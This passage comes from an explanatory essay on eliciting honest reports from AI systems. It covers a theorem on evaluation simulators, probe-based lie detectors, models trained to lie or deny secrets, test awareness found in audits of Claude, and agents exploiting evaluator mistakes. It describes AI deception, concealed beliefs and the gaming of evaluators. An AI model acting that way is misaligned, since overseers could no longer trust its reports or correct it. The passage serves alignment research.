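Under the training conditions, the most probable verdict is always the most probable truth, so the same policies are best for both goals. An agent that pursues Ũ as well as possible under all conditions is therefore also optimal by U during training, and counts as robustly capable there. Under a condition where the evaluator makes mistakes, it gives the most probable verdict instead of its best guess at the truth. Since the strategy may produce any agent that is robustly capable in training, it may produce this one.

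A companion theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes in training follow a pattern the agent can learn. Suppose the weather report includes the time, and the evaluator marks "sunny" as correct for every warm reading, even at midnight. An honest agent then loses marks on warm nights. Every agent with the best possible score is an evaluation simulator, so dishonesty is guaranteed here rather than merely possible. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If an evaluator who knows the truth presses the wrong button 5 per cent of the time, a true answer is still marked correct 95 per cent of the time.

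The companion theorem is probably the more worrying of the two in practice, because human raters make predictable mistakes. But it assumes an agent that has learned to exploit every such mistake, and real training usually stops well short of that.

### How much the theorem rules out

The result is about what developers can be sure of, and it depends heavily on the indifference condition. A strategy is indifferent if developers can't exclude any capable agent as its product, and the conclusion is that they can't exclude a particular one, the evaluation simulator. The proof adds that the evaluation simulator is among the agents that pass.

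Friedl and colleagues' abstract omits this condition. It claims that no strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The proof doesn't support a claim that broad, because a training algorithm could use only behaviour and still have a bias that always leads it to the honest agent. Developers who could prove it had this bias would no longer be indifferent.

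The theorem also rules out only the certainty of getting an honest agent. It is consistent with a strategy that produces one in 999 runs out of 1,000, and with a strategy that never does. Developers could gather evidence about the odds by keeping a sunshine recorder out of training and using it to test the finished agent beside the vent. If the agent answered "dull", that would be evidence that it wasn't simulating the original evaluator. It might still be predicting the verdict of whoever eventually checks, and such an agent would fail only on questions that nobody can ever check.

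### A bias towards honest reporting

Christiano and colleagues looked for a property, such as simplicity, that would make training produce the direct translator even if both reporters gave the same answers. The translator needs only rules for converting the relevant concepts, while the simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons. But the translator may have to grow with the AI's model, whereas the simulator's size depends only on the person. If so, the simulator would be simpler once the AI's model was large enough.

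Favoring speed is more promising, because the translator can reuse the AI's work in figuring out what happened to the diamond, while the simulator has to reason through the whole scene as a person would. But with 10¹³ variables in the AI's model, even looking up the answer could take longer than simulating a person. Which is faster depends on how hard the training questions are to reason through, and Christiano and colleagues left open whether a clever choice of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

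Eliciting Latent Knowledge also considers rewarding reporters that use only the early stages of the AI's computation. The translator can answer as soon as the AI has predicted the theft, but the simulator has to wait for the finished video. This fails if a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, because the AI can then tell that people will see nothing wrong before it can tell whether the diamond will be there. A reporter that gives the earliest answer it can justify to a human judge will say that the diamond is safe.

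*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes relying on generalisation more directly. During training, developers tell a language model how good the oversight of its answers is, and this quality varies. When the model is in use, they ask it for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. The hope is that the model already has some idea of what such an evaluator would know. But "ideal evaluator" could mean one who knows the truth or just a very careful version of the evaluators in training, and training examples that people can check may fit both meanings.

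### Looking inside

Developers can examine a model's internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to predict something from them, such as whether a statement is true. Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not cover strategies that use this kind of evidence. But training a probe requires labelled examples, and the labels can reintroduce the same ambiguity.

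*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell allies the bit and give rivals the opposite value. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either one.

He measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the bit is 1 than to one where it is 0. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe has every case backwards. He used rewards to train a version of the model Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals in every test. A probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, and one trained on both kinds had 1.000. Someone who saw only the low result might have concluded that the model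 had stopped representing the truth.

The better probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including rival conversations labeled with the true bit. Someone had to know the truth when the model was lying to label those conversations, and the weather reporter's developers lack that knowledge. The game's prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than a belief. When the models had to infer the bit, none of those tested deceived reliably.

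Other studies of probes find a similar dependence on the training examples. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth or lie they were trained on. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, and found that the biggest difference between the probes was their training data. Some mixtures of examples separate lying from things that merely accompany it better than others.

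### Do the models believe what the testers think?

To test a lie detector, researchers need models that say one thing and believe another. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to produce the sentence automatically. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them held beliefs that contradicted what they said.

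They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Some believed the user was a woman. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, these models used the feminine *contente*, but they denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels honest. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table compares median scores for the new models with those for the models they were built from, which were prompted to lie.

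| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A detector that caught 40 per cent of lies and cleared 90 per cent of honest answers would also score 0.65. Another language model, which read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. They also found an error in how an earlier study had calibrated its probe. Correcting it reduced the share of lies the probe caught, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent.

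Across 31 models, all four detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. Cooney and colleagues think that lie detectors may still be useful alongside other kinds of audit, but that current ones can't support confident claims about what a model believes. None of their models had been trained against the detectors, so a model that had learned to evade them might be harder to catch.

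### Getting an answer in words

A probe tests for one thing, chosen in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and Chua (2025) instead trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. These oracles recovered information that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that was absent from the text it was reading. In one demonstration, a model gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word.

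*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need labelled answers. One module describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The two train together, so the description has to preserve enough information for the reconstruction to work. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they supported this finding with independent methods.

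This avoids the ambiguity in Jayabahu's labels, since nobody has to say what is true. But the two modules could reconstruct activations perfectly using a private code in which "sunny" meant something else. A good reconstruction alone therefore doesn't show that the words have their usual meaning. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method found signs of test awareness on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark. The post also warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on the network layer examined.

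Information in the activations also counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Anthropic tested whether Claude uses a set of representations called the J-space. Once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. Representations that guide reasoning in this way are better candidates for beliefs than those a probe can merely decode.

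*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to know something and deny it, then compared ways of helping an auditor guess what it was. Reading the activations consistently helped, but the most effective methods included starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and letting it finish the sentence. This works on a model that has learned to hide what it knows, but there is less reason to expect it to work on an evaluation simulator, which has learned to give the answer people would accept.

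### From sunshine to happiness

Friedl and colleagues first prove a more general result, which applies beyond questions and answers to any two goals that favour the same policies throughout training but diverge elsewhere. For example, Y could be the happiness of the man's neighbour instead of the sunshine. If developers train a helper on cases where an evaluator judges her happiness correctly, the goals "make her happy" and "get the evaluator to judge that she is happy" will earn the same rewards. The score can depend only on what the evaluator observes, such as her smile, her words or a report from a friend, so no arrow runs from her happiness to the score. Similarly, the people who rated pictures of worlds could judge only what they saw, which didn't include the mass killing.

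A helper that acts is more dangerous than a weather reporter in one respect, because it is more likely to exploit an evaluator's mistakes. The reporter can't move the thermometer, so it runs into those mistakes only by accident. The system that guards the diamond searches for the plan whose video looks best, so it is likely to find plans that look good only because the evaluator is wrong, as in the problem of siren worlds.

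An honest reporter would help because the evaluator could ask it about each plan before approving one. In the diagram, this adds a path from the latent variable through the AI's answer to the score. Christiano and colleagues argue that honest answers to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, may be enough to define an acceptable utility function even for a very powerful AI. But an AI could understand those questions perfectly and still be an evaluation simulator, much as it could understand the request for a fusion generator and still offer the design that leaks.

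All of this assumes that the AI's model has a variable for the question to refer to. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent share the same variables and names for them, and leave ontology mismatch for later work. Their theorem therefore applies even after the concept-matching part of the pointers problem has been solved. Without shared variables, it may be unclear what honesty requires. If a woman asks whether her brother is still depressed, and the AI's model contains only his sleep, his worries and his work, the AI has no belief about "depression" to report until someone decides what the word should stand for.
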